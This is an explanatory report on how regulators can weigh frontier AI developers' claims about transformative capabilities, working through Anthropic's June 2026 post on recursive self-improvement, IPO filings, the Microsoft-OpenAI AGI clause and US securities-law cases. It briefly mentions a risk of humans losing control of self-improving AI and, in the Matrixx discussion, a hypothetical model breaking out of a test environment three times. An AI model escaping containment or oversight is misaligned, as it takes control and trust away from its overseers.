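# How Regulators Should Weigh AI Developers' Public Claims About Transformative Capabilities

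## The claims and the officials who must judge them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In blog posts, interviews, product launches and securities filings, their executives often say they are close to a transformative capability, and sometimes that they already have one. A transformative capability is an AI ability that would change the economy, science or security on a large scale. These executives usually own part of the company and raise money for it, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence for their claims.

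Government officials have to decide how to respond to developers' announcements. If they believe every announcement, they will spend effort on dangers that do not exist, but if they dismiss every announcement, they will also dismiss any that are true.

Four statements from 2025 and 2026 show the range of developers' claims. Two concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human work.

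- In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told reporters in London that AI with the full range of human mental abilities would probably start to emerge within five to ten years.
- In July 2025 Elon Musk launched xAI's Grok 4 model. He called it better than PhD level in every academic subject and expected it to discover useful new technology by the end of 2026.
- In December 2025 OpenAI published a blog post on recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI described it as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.
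- On June 4, 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that AI was already speeding up its own AI research. It added that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

Hassabis made a forecast that nobody can check before 2030. Musk praised a product that xAI was starting to sell. Anthropic published figures from its own records and expressed a fear about where they lead.

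### Sales talk, disclosure or warning

An official can read a developer's claim about transformative AI as sales talk, disclosure or a warning. Sales talk is meant to attract customers, investors or recruits, and it contains little that anyone could hold the company to. Disclosure states facts on which investors and the public may rely, so the company has to get them right. A warning tells people outside the company about a danger while they still have time to act.

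On the web page for its share offering, Anthropic called AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and suggested that it could bring cures for major diseases within reach. This is clearly sales talk, with no number or date to check. Lawyers call such vague praise puffery, and officials can usually let it pass. They have more reason to step in when sales talk is specific and false. AI washing is the common name for overstating what a company's AI does or how much the company uses it.

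The June post is more useful for questions of disclosure. In it, Anthropic stated that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Someone with access to the company's records could check that figure, and an investor might pay more for the shares because of it.

In the post, Anthropic also warned that recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and Scientific American quoted its view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) accepted the warning. He argued that the company had even understated the danger, and that a pause without China was not feasible.

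So a single document supports all three readings, and its timing alone does little to settle which is right. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for selling shares to the public. The post on recursive self-improvement followed three days later. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was preparing to go public while asking the industry to pause. A company that warns of its product's power is also advertising that power, as a cynic will point out. But investors have reasons to dislike a company that wants the option to halt its own line of business, and a company that cared only about the share price might have kept quiet.

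Officials often learn of these claims from reports that misstate them. According to the headline on Nolan's article, Anthropic was urging a global pause, but the company had asked only for the option of one. Goldstein wrote that Claude could run its operating code fifty-two times faster than eleven months earlier. Anthropic had in fact reported the results of a test in which it gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run faster. The model of May 2025 sped the code up about threefold on average, and the model of April 2026 about fifty-twofold. Both figures compare the result with the code Anthropic supplied, and neither measures how fast Claude itself runs, so an official who relied on Goldstein's summary would be judging a claim Anthropic never made.

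### Where the claims appear

A company takes more care over some documents than others. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a form called the S-1. The S-1 describes the business and its finances, and lists risk factors, which explain to investors what could go wrong.

AI companies have an odd problem when they write risk factors for investors, since some of their own staff think the product could end civilisation. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirised this in September with invented risk factors, one of which offered no guarantee against the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's real S-1 came out in October. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, judged in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the company had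 played down the danger in the filing while making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. That is one commentator's view, but it gives officials a reason to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells everyone else.

Filings also contain forward-looking statements, which are predictions and plans. US law protects these under certain conditions, so companies take care to label them. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter that ended on September 30, is typical. In it, the company labels both its targets for its Starship rocket and its plans to expand its computing capacity as forward-looking, and cautions readers not to place undue reliance on any of these statements.

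A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer's own safety policy requires new precautions, so a developer that announces it has reached one is also committing itself to take them. An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. One example is METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. In the June post, Anthropic cited METR's finding of "at least" 16 hours for its model Claude Mythos Preview, a result at the upper end of what METR could measure.

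### Who does the judging

No authority has the job of deciding whether a developer's claim about AI is true. Several have part of it.

| Authority | What it looks for | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC | Statements that mislead investors | Review filings, demand documents and testimony, sue companies and executives |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive claims to consumers and business customers | Demand information, sue, obtain orders that restrict later claims |
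| State attorneys general | Deception under state consumer and securities laws | Investigate, sue for penalties |
| California, under its frontier AI law (in force since January 2026) | Whether large developers publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, under its RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Similar duties for large developers | An office in the state's financial regulator oversees developers; the attorney general can sue |
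| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Whether general-purpose models meet the duties in the EU's AI Act | Request documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine developers |
| Testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Whether a capability is real and how dangerous it is | Test models, mostly by agreement with the developer |
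| Security agencies and export-control officials | Whether a capability threatens national security | Make classified assessments, restrict access to a technology |

SEC staff read a company's S-1 and ask the company to correct or explain passages, but they do not vouch for the business or test the technology. When the SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective in November, it let the sale go ahead without agreeing with anything the company had said about AI.

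The SEC, the FTC and the attorneys general have the strongest powers to punish false statements, but they don't specialize in running difficult tests on frontier models. The testing institutes have that skill but cannot punish anyone. The EU AI Office comes closest to having both, but only for models that developers offer in Europe.

A true claim is even harder to assign to an agency. If Anthropic's account of its progress is accurate in every detail, nobody has deceived investors or customers, and the SEC and the FTC have nothing to pursue. The danger the company describes would be just as serious, and the institutes, the security agencies and legislators would be responsible for responding to it.

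Security officials can move quickly. According to Goldstein, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Goldstein also noted reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. If those reports are correct, one part of the US government may know much about what these models can do, while the officials who read Anthropic's filings know only what the company has published.

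### Listed and private developers

It also matters whether the developer is listed, meaning that its shares trade on a public exchange. A listed company in the United States must publish quarterly and annual reports certified by its chief executive. Investors trade on what it says, so a false statement can hurt many of them within hours, and both the SEC and the shareholders can sue over it.

A private company files fewer reports and has fewer investors who could be misled. It still may not defraud those investors, and the FTC, the attorneys general and the EU AI Office have authority over it whether or not it is public. Fortune quoted OpenAI as saying that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company".

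Most frontier developers are now listed or belong to a listed company. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been public for many years, as have Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. xAI belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. SpaceX filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on May 20, 2026, and began trading on the Nasdaq in June. Musk was speaking for a private company when he praised Grok 4 in July 2025. If he repeated the remark today, he would be speaking as chief executive of a listed one, and the SEC would have more reason to examine it.

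Anthropic made the same change more recently. It filed its public registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on November 19. The offering closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion before expenses, from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, bought a further $26 billion of stock in a private sale, so two other listed developers now have a financial interest in what people believe about Anthropic.

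CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the price reached $114.99 on the first day, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon. A statement that moves the share price by one dollar therefore changes the company's value by more than $17 billion. Anthropic also has reasons other than its share price to publish warnings. It is a public benefit corporation, which, as Axios explains, must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI.

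OpenAI is still private as of early December 2026. It also filed confidentially for an IPO in June, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering in 2026, and the target is now 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

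Altman's explanation for the delay raises the same three questions as the other claims. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported him saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. He said this in a week of similar statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) noted that Altman and Musk had since backed the idea. But Ma also recalled that OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June, when a top consideration was SpaceX's offering, after which the shares jumped and then fell quickly. Safety may have been the main reason by September, but an official could not establish that from the interview.

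## Splitting a statement into claims that can be checked

Developers rarely make one claim at a time. A single announcement may report a figure, predict where the figure will go and advise governments on what to do about it, so an official who asks whether the whole announcement is true won't get a useful answer. The first step is to take it apart sentence by sentence and label each one. Five labels cover nearly everything:

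- A present fact is something that has happened or is the case now.
- A forecast is something the speaker expects to happen.
- An opinion is a judgement that people with the same evidence could reasonably dispute.
- A hypothetical risk is a harm that might happen, with no claim that it will.
- A promise commits the speaker to doing something.

If a sentence needs two labels, the official should split it into two claims. The labels matter because securities law treats a false statement of fact more harshly than a failed forecast.

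The official then briefly records, for each piece, whether it has a number, a unit, a period and something to compare it with, and what observation would show it to be false, and by what date. If nobody can name such an observation, the claim may still be worth hearing, but no investigator should spend time trying to verify it. The official should also note the audience and the forum, because nobody checks each figure before a chief executive says it on stage.

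In autumn 2025, for example, Dario Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic that AI was writing 90% of the code. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code, Amodei said this was so on many teams, though not uniformly. Various articles reported the 90% figure. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of merged code (code added to the company's shared codebase). The share would be nearer 90% only if one also counted code such as single-use scripts. Redwood put little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff figures and much more in precise statements in system cards, where Anthropic has more safeguards against error.

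### Anthropic's June post, piece by piece

Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* for general readers and published it on the company's website. Prospective investors also had reason to read it, since the company had sent its draft S-1 to the SEC three days earlier. Here are eight claims from the piece.

| Claim | Label | What would show it false | By when |
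| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026 | Present fact | Code records with a lower share | Now |
| The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Present fact | Code records for both periods | Now |
| The median of 130 research staff estimated 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI | Present fact (the answers) and opinion (the estimate) | The poll responses; for the estimate, a controlled trial | Now |
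| If the trend holds, AI could handle tasks that take a skilled person days in 2026, and weeks in 2027 | Forecast | Tests on tasks of that length | End of 2026 and of 2027 |
| Recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | Forecast | Nothing | No date |
| Full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control | Hypothetical risk | Nothing, until such systems exist | No date |
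| The world would benefit from having the option of a pause | Opinion | Nothing | No date |
| Anthropic will organise discussions with policymakers and others and publish the results | Promise | No discussions or no publication | "In the coming months" |

The 80% figure is the easiest to audit. In a footnote, Anthropic defined it as the share of lines merged to production that it could attribute to Claude. Software generates some of the remaining lines automatically, so they aren't all human work. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. An auditor with the code records and the rule for attributing a line to Claude could recompute the share.

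The eightfold figure needs more care because Anthropic gave two versions of it. At the top of the post, it says its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Further down, it compares current output with 2024 alone. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb, so including 2025 raises the baseline. The two versions therefore can't both be exact. The wording is probably loose, but an auditor would have to ask Anthropic which baseline it used.

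The eightfold figure is an average across active contributors, and Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months as active, according to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR (Kwa, 2026). If occasional coders stopped writing code, the average would rise without anyone working faster, although Kwa thought this was unlikely to have happened. Anthropic itself called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

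The poll responses would confirm the fourfold median, but the staff may still have misjudged their own output. In a METR trial, developers using AI believed they had finished their work 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer (Quartz, 2026). The trial is decent evidence that people are bad at timing themselves, but poor evidence that Anthropic's staff gained nothing, because it tested tools from early 2025 and METR has since found some evidence of a real speedup. Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold. People can also work faster on things that matter less, so METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in its own survey in May.

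A correct figure can still mislead if the official doesn't know how the company chose the cases. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than a human researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. On 127 other moments, where the human's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The judge in these tests was a copy of Claude.

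The post presents the same claim about code quality as both opinion and fact. In the body, Favaro and Clark wrote that staff did not fully agree, but that many believed Claude's code was now roughly as good as human code. In a highlighted version of the passage, they left out the disagreement and stated as fact that the code was roughly as good. They also expected Claude's code to be better than human code "within the year", which might mean by December 2026 or by June 2027.

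Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which is an opinion. It came closest to a commitment a few sentences later, writing that if there were systems for verifying that other developers had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a forecast of the company's own conduct, not a promise, and it depends on conditions that nobody had met. Anthropic plainly promised only to research how a pause could work, hold discussions and publish the results. An official could reasonably ask what it has published so far.

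The forecast about longer tasks has dates, and METR's measurements can help check it. But METR's test was already near its ceiling with Mythos Preview, so checking the forecast requires new and longer tasks. The forecast about recursive self-improvement is much harder to check. If recursive self-improvement never happened, Anthropic could still say that it "could" have, and nobody has a measure of how prepared most institutions are.

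### What the code figures leave open

A reader can easily slide from "Claude writes most of the code" to "AI research is going several times faster". Kwa worked out how much of that inference the eightfold figure supports. He used a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, for output that depends on two inputs, in this case code and everything else a researcher does. If AI helps only with the code, the formula reduces to

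U = M^β

where M is the multiple by which code output rose, β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the multiple by which a researcher's total output rose. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other research work, and the answer stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91.

Research also uses computing power, which extra code doesn't supply. Kwa used an estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of AI research is roughly the labour multiple to the power 0.55, times the compute multiple to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the pace. So an eightfold rise in code, taken at face value, implies that the speed of research less than doubles.

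The face value may be too high. If AI uses more lines than a person to do the same thing, useful code rises by less than the line count. Kwa tried correcting for this with a factor of 1.83, which he called sketchy, and the researcher's estimated gain fell to around 2. Staff may also be producing a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. But Kwa assumed that AI gives no help outside coding, and even a 1.3-fold speedup there would raise the estimated gain from 2.8 to 3.2. His central guess was about 2.5, though he said some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

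In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put its overall acceleration "well short of" a doubling. Kwa pointed out that this fits his result, since he estimated what a researcher produces and the company estimated the pace of the whole effort. METR later measured the acceleration with access to internal data, and the worked case near the end of this report covers its findings.

The 80% share is even less useful for this purpose. As Redwood argued, nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a speedup, because AI lets people generate large amounts of low-value code with little effort. Anthropic also reported that human code review had become a bottleneck, so some of the extra code may still be unread.

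A claim of scientific progress goes a step further and should be backed by a count of discoveries, though discoveries are awkward to count. In August, METR (2026) suggested counting solutions to problems on pre-existing lists, such as David Hilbert's famous list or Ben Green's 100 open problems, or tracking how fast mathematicians tighten known bounds. A developer can't pad a list that mathematicians wrote years ago. But METR called the count crude, and it found it hard to establish how fast people were solving problems on the longer list associated with Paul Erdős before AI.

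### "AGI" and the contract that tried to define it

Some claims can't be checked because a key term in them has no agreed test. The best-known example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has several possible readings, and a developer can choose whichever one makes its claim true. "Most" could refer to occupations or to wages. It is also unclear whether a system outperforms humans if it beats the average worker but not a good one, or if it does better work at ten times the cost.

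"Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond the best humans in almost every field. Claims of superintelligence have the same problem, and they are also hard to test because people have to write the tests. METR has already had trouble writing tasks long enough for current models.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a strong financial reason to define AGI in terms that could be checked. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) explains that if OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Yet their 36-page 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

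The companies then defined AGI by profit, according to a December 2024 report in The Information, a technology news site. Their 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could check the profits, although "able to generate" leaves room for argument. But this tests earnings, and OpenAI might make $100 billion from a very popular chatbot, or build something generally intelligent and never make much money from it.

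In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft switched to having a panel of independent experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030, all depended on the verdict (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's announcement named no panel members and gave no test for them to apply, so the public did not learn how the panel would decide. The same deal extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI, which made the panel's verdict matter less.

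In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. Then on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap, and that Microsoft's licence through 2032 would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was dead, and the AI news outlet The Decoder also reported that it was gone. After seven years on the question, with expensive lawyers and far better access to the technology than most regulators will ever get, the two companies wrote a deal that didn't depend on the answer.

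When a developer announces that it has achieved AGI, the official should ask what the company means by the term and assess whatever claim the answer contains. The company might mean, for example, that its system completes most tasks in a published set for less than a contractor charges, which the official can check. The official should record the announcement itself as an opinion.

"Recursive self-improvement" is easier to check, because Anthropic defined it as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". An auditor could at least ask whether people still chose the experiments. But people may already be using the term more loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the phrase became popular on social media after the June post, in which Anthropic's main evidence was about coding productivity.

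### Common misreadings

People often report a forecast as if it were a fact. Axios quoted Clark accurately, including his "could" and "if that happens", but closed by telling readers that AI that builds itself "is on the horizon". Others add a date. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic had warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. The company gave no such date, so an official who copied it into a briefing would be giving ministers an invented deadline.

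Coverage of the pause made a similar mistake. SiliconANGLE (2026) presented a globally coordinated pause or slowdown as Anthropic's solution. Nolan wrote that the company advocated a pause "but only if" several well-resourced labs agreed to stop, but Anthropic had been listing what any meaningful pause would require. Even Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, which quotes the sentence in full, later refers to "the call for a pause". ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence and would have welcomed such a call, corrected this in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, arguing that the company's language was deliberately vague.

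A headline can also change what a number appears to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* presents a share of Anthropic's merged code as a share of Claude's own code. "Its own code" suggests that the model is building itself, which Anthropic had written was not yet happening.

Officials can also easily merge a measured figure with an inference drawn from it. An official who trusts the 80% figure may accept that recursive self-improvement is near, and one who doubts that forecast may reject the figure as well. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, separated the two when he spoke to Scientific American. He acknowledged that more AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful, but he did not see it as "a great leap".

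## Testing a claim under securities law

US securities law tests each claim according to its label from the previous step. Most cases depend on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In connection with the purchase or sale of a security, the rule forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the speaker's other statements misleading.

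An investor who sues under the rule must prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, that it was connected with a purchase or sale of securities, and that the speaker acted with scienter, meaning recklessness or intent to deceive. The investor must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss.

### Materiality

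A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much it has to matter. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and then proposed to take over the rest. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about National's control. An appeals court agreed, holding that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

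The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low because managers afraid of lawsuits might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which would not help them make decisions. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, meaning that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. TSC had not told shareholders that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it had told them that National owned 34% of the shares and had nominated half the directors, and the Court declined to rule that the omission was material without a trial.

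The total mix of information available to investors is large for AI companies because they publish so much. If Anthropic had left its 80% code figure out of its October S-1, investors would have missed little, since it had already published the figure in the June post.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same standard to Rule 10b-5 cases, including those about events that may never happen. The arrival of a transformative capability is usually such an event. Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From 1976 its officers talked to Combustion Engineering about a merger, and in 1977 and 1978 the company publicly denied the negotiations three times. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares in the meantime sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

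Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two sides agree on price and structure, since so many talks collapse. The Court rejected this rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company. As an earlier judge had noted, a takeover is the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, so even early talks with a high failure rate can be material. The Court also rejected the idea that investors can't cope with uncertain news.

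An example with invented numbers shows how this works for AI. Suppose a developer would be worth $100 billion if it never built a system that could do most AI research by itself, and $1 trillion if it did. If p is the probability that it succeeds, the company's value in billions of dollars is roughly

V = 100 + 900p

Investors think there is a 2% chance that the system will work, so the company trades at $118 billion. Its researchers have seen test results that lead them to put the chance at 5%, which would make the company worth $145 billion. The results are worth $27 billion to shareholders, or about 23% of the company's value, even though the researchers still think there is a 95% chance that the system will never work. By comparison, a signed contract certain to add $1 billion would change the value by less than 1%.

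SEC staff have long accepted 5% as a rough first guide to whether an error in a company's accounts matters, but they warn companies not to rely on it alone. If an official applied that guide here, the test results would be material once they raised investors' estimate from 2% to about 2.7%.

Courts don't actually multiply an event's probability by its magnitude, and that method would be easy to abuse, because a large enough payoff would make any laboratory rumour material. *Basic* limits the problem by requiring evidence of the probability. The Court's examples were board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. For a developer, one engineer's excitement would not be enough, but equivalent evidence might be a board decision that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or an order for computing power that makes sense only if the new system works.

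Evidence about AI risks often consists of a few alarming incidents, without a reliable estimate of how often they occur. Matrixx Initiatives had evidence of this kind about Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of its sales. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it, and by September 2003 one of them had seen ten cases. Matrixx kept this from investors while forecasting that revenue would grow by more than 50%, and later by 80%.

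In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the company argued that reports of adverse events could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011) quotes the Court's reasoning that the mere existence of such reports is not enough, but the "something more" required can come from their "source, content, and context".

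Matrixx could still have withheld the reports if they hadn't made its public statements misleading. Instead it called any link between Zicam and loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading", according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*. Similarly, a developer that knows its main model has broken out of a test environment three times can't tell investors that the model is fully contained and then argue that three cases are too few to matter.

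### Praise and opinion

In legal terms, puffery is a statement too vague to be material. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in 2022 in *Macomb County Employees' Retirement System v. Align Technology*. That court hears federal appeals from California and other western states, so its decisions matter to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based in San Francisco.

Growth in China at Align, which makes Invisalign braces, fell from around 70% to between 20% and 30% in the second quarter of 2019. During those months its executives called China "a great growth market" and told analysts they saw "tremendous growth" there. When the figures came out in July, the shares fell by about 27%, wiping out some $5.4 billion in market value. A pension fund sued over twelve statements and lost on all of them.

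The court held that six of the statements were puffery, because nobody can objectively verify a word like "great" and investors know how to discount an executive's optimism. It added that general optimism can be fraudulent when circumstances are clearly bad, but Align's sales in China were still growing, though more slowly. The fund's challenges to the other six statements failed for different reasons. Three of those statements, for instance, made factual assertions that the complaint did not contradict.

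By this standard, Anthropic's 80% code figure is too precise to be puffery. Musk's claim that Grok 4 is better than PhD level in every academic subject is a closer case. "PhD level" has no settled meaning, but because the claim covers every subject, a clear failure in one might disprove it. Musk's lawyers would probably argue that no investor took the claim literally.

The U.S. Supreme Court set a separate test for opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government then sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares argued that the stated belief was false.

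The Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says "I believe" her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival has launched a sharper one without her knowledge, her statement is still true because it reports what she believes. Without "I believe", the same claim would be a false statement of fact.

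A statement of opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or if it includes a false claim of fact, as when an executive giving her opinion of her company's televisions wrongly says they use a patented technology. An opinion can also mislead by omission. Investors may reasonably assume that a company looked into a matter before giving its view, so a company that did not look, or whose own inquiry pointed the other way, may have to say so. The company does not have to mention every fact that weighs against its opinion.

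*Omnicare* concerned a registration statement, but the Ninth Circuit applied the same standards to Rule 10b-5 in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017). So if a developer says it believes its newest model is safe to release, one researcher's dissent would not make the statement misleading. But investors would have a serious argument that it was misleading if the company had skipped its usual tests, or if its whole safety team had advised against release.

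### Silence and intent

Rule 10b-5 is much weaker against silence. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%. SEC rules require companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their income, so investors argued that Macquarie's silence was itself fraud.

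In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b) does not cover pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing on a subject. It does cover half-truths, which leave out something that qualifies what the speaker has said. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a half-truth to a child telling his parents he had dessert when he ate a whole cake, and a pure omission to the child never mentioning the cake.

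So a developer that says nothing about an alarming unreleased model doesn't violate this part of the rule. It might if it announced that its models had passed every test for dangerous capabilities when a stronger unreleased one had failed. Labaton's *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, from a law firm that represents investors, warned that the ruling could encourage companies to stay silent on troubling topics. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules against a company that omits a known trend, but shareholders can't sue over the omission under Rule 10b-5 unless it makes something the company said misleading.

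Even a plainly false statement is not fraud under Rule 10b-5 without scienter, the required state of mind. Congress wanted to discourage speculative lawsuits, so the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires a complaint to set out facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), shareholders accused a maker of fibre-optic equipment of exaggerating demand for its products. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh the innocent explanations against the guilty one. A lawsuit survives only if a reasonable person would find the inference of scienter "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

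The investors in Matrixx passed this test. The company had received repeated reports of users losing their sense of smell, and the Supreme Court found it at least as likely that Matrixx kept quiet because it understood how the reports would affect the market as because it thought they were meaningless.

AI executives usually have a good innocent explanation for their claims, which is that they believe them. Many predicted very powerful AI long before they had shares to sell. Amodei's remark that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code would probably not be fraud even if it was wrong, because loose speech is a more likely explanation than deceit. Investors would need something like an internal test report showing that the speaker knew the claim was false.

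Under parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, the SEC only has to prove negligence to act against misleading statements a company makes when selling securities to raise money.

### Forecasts

The 1995 Act also created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, because executives who feared a lawsuit over every missed target would stop giving investors forecasts. A company is protected if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautions about what could make the result different. Without such cautions, it is still protected unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading, and proof of recklessness isn't enough.

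Only one of the two conditions has to hold. The Ninth Circuit has therefore ruled that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant when a company gives proper cautions, so even a forecast the speaker disbelieved can escape liability. But the cautions must be specific to the business, and courts reject boilerplate.

The safe harbour covers only the forecast itself. In a 2017 case, *In re Quality Systems*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't protect a false statement about the present by attaching it to a prediction. If a developer says "our system already does half of our researchers' work and will do all of it by 2028", the first half of the sentence isn't protected. The safe harbour also applies only to private lawsuits, so it doesn't prevent SEC enforcement.

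Congress excluded initial public offerings, where investors have the least history to go on, from the statutory protection for forecasts. Anthropic's forecasts in its October S-1 therefore lacked that protection, but similar forecasts in its future quarterly reports can have it. Newly listing companies can still rely on an older doctrine, developed by judges, under which strong enough warnings can make a hopeful forecast immaterial. In 1993, for example, a federal appeals court dismissed claims over the bonds that had financed the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City because the prospectus had warned plainly that the casino might not earn enough to pay its debts.

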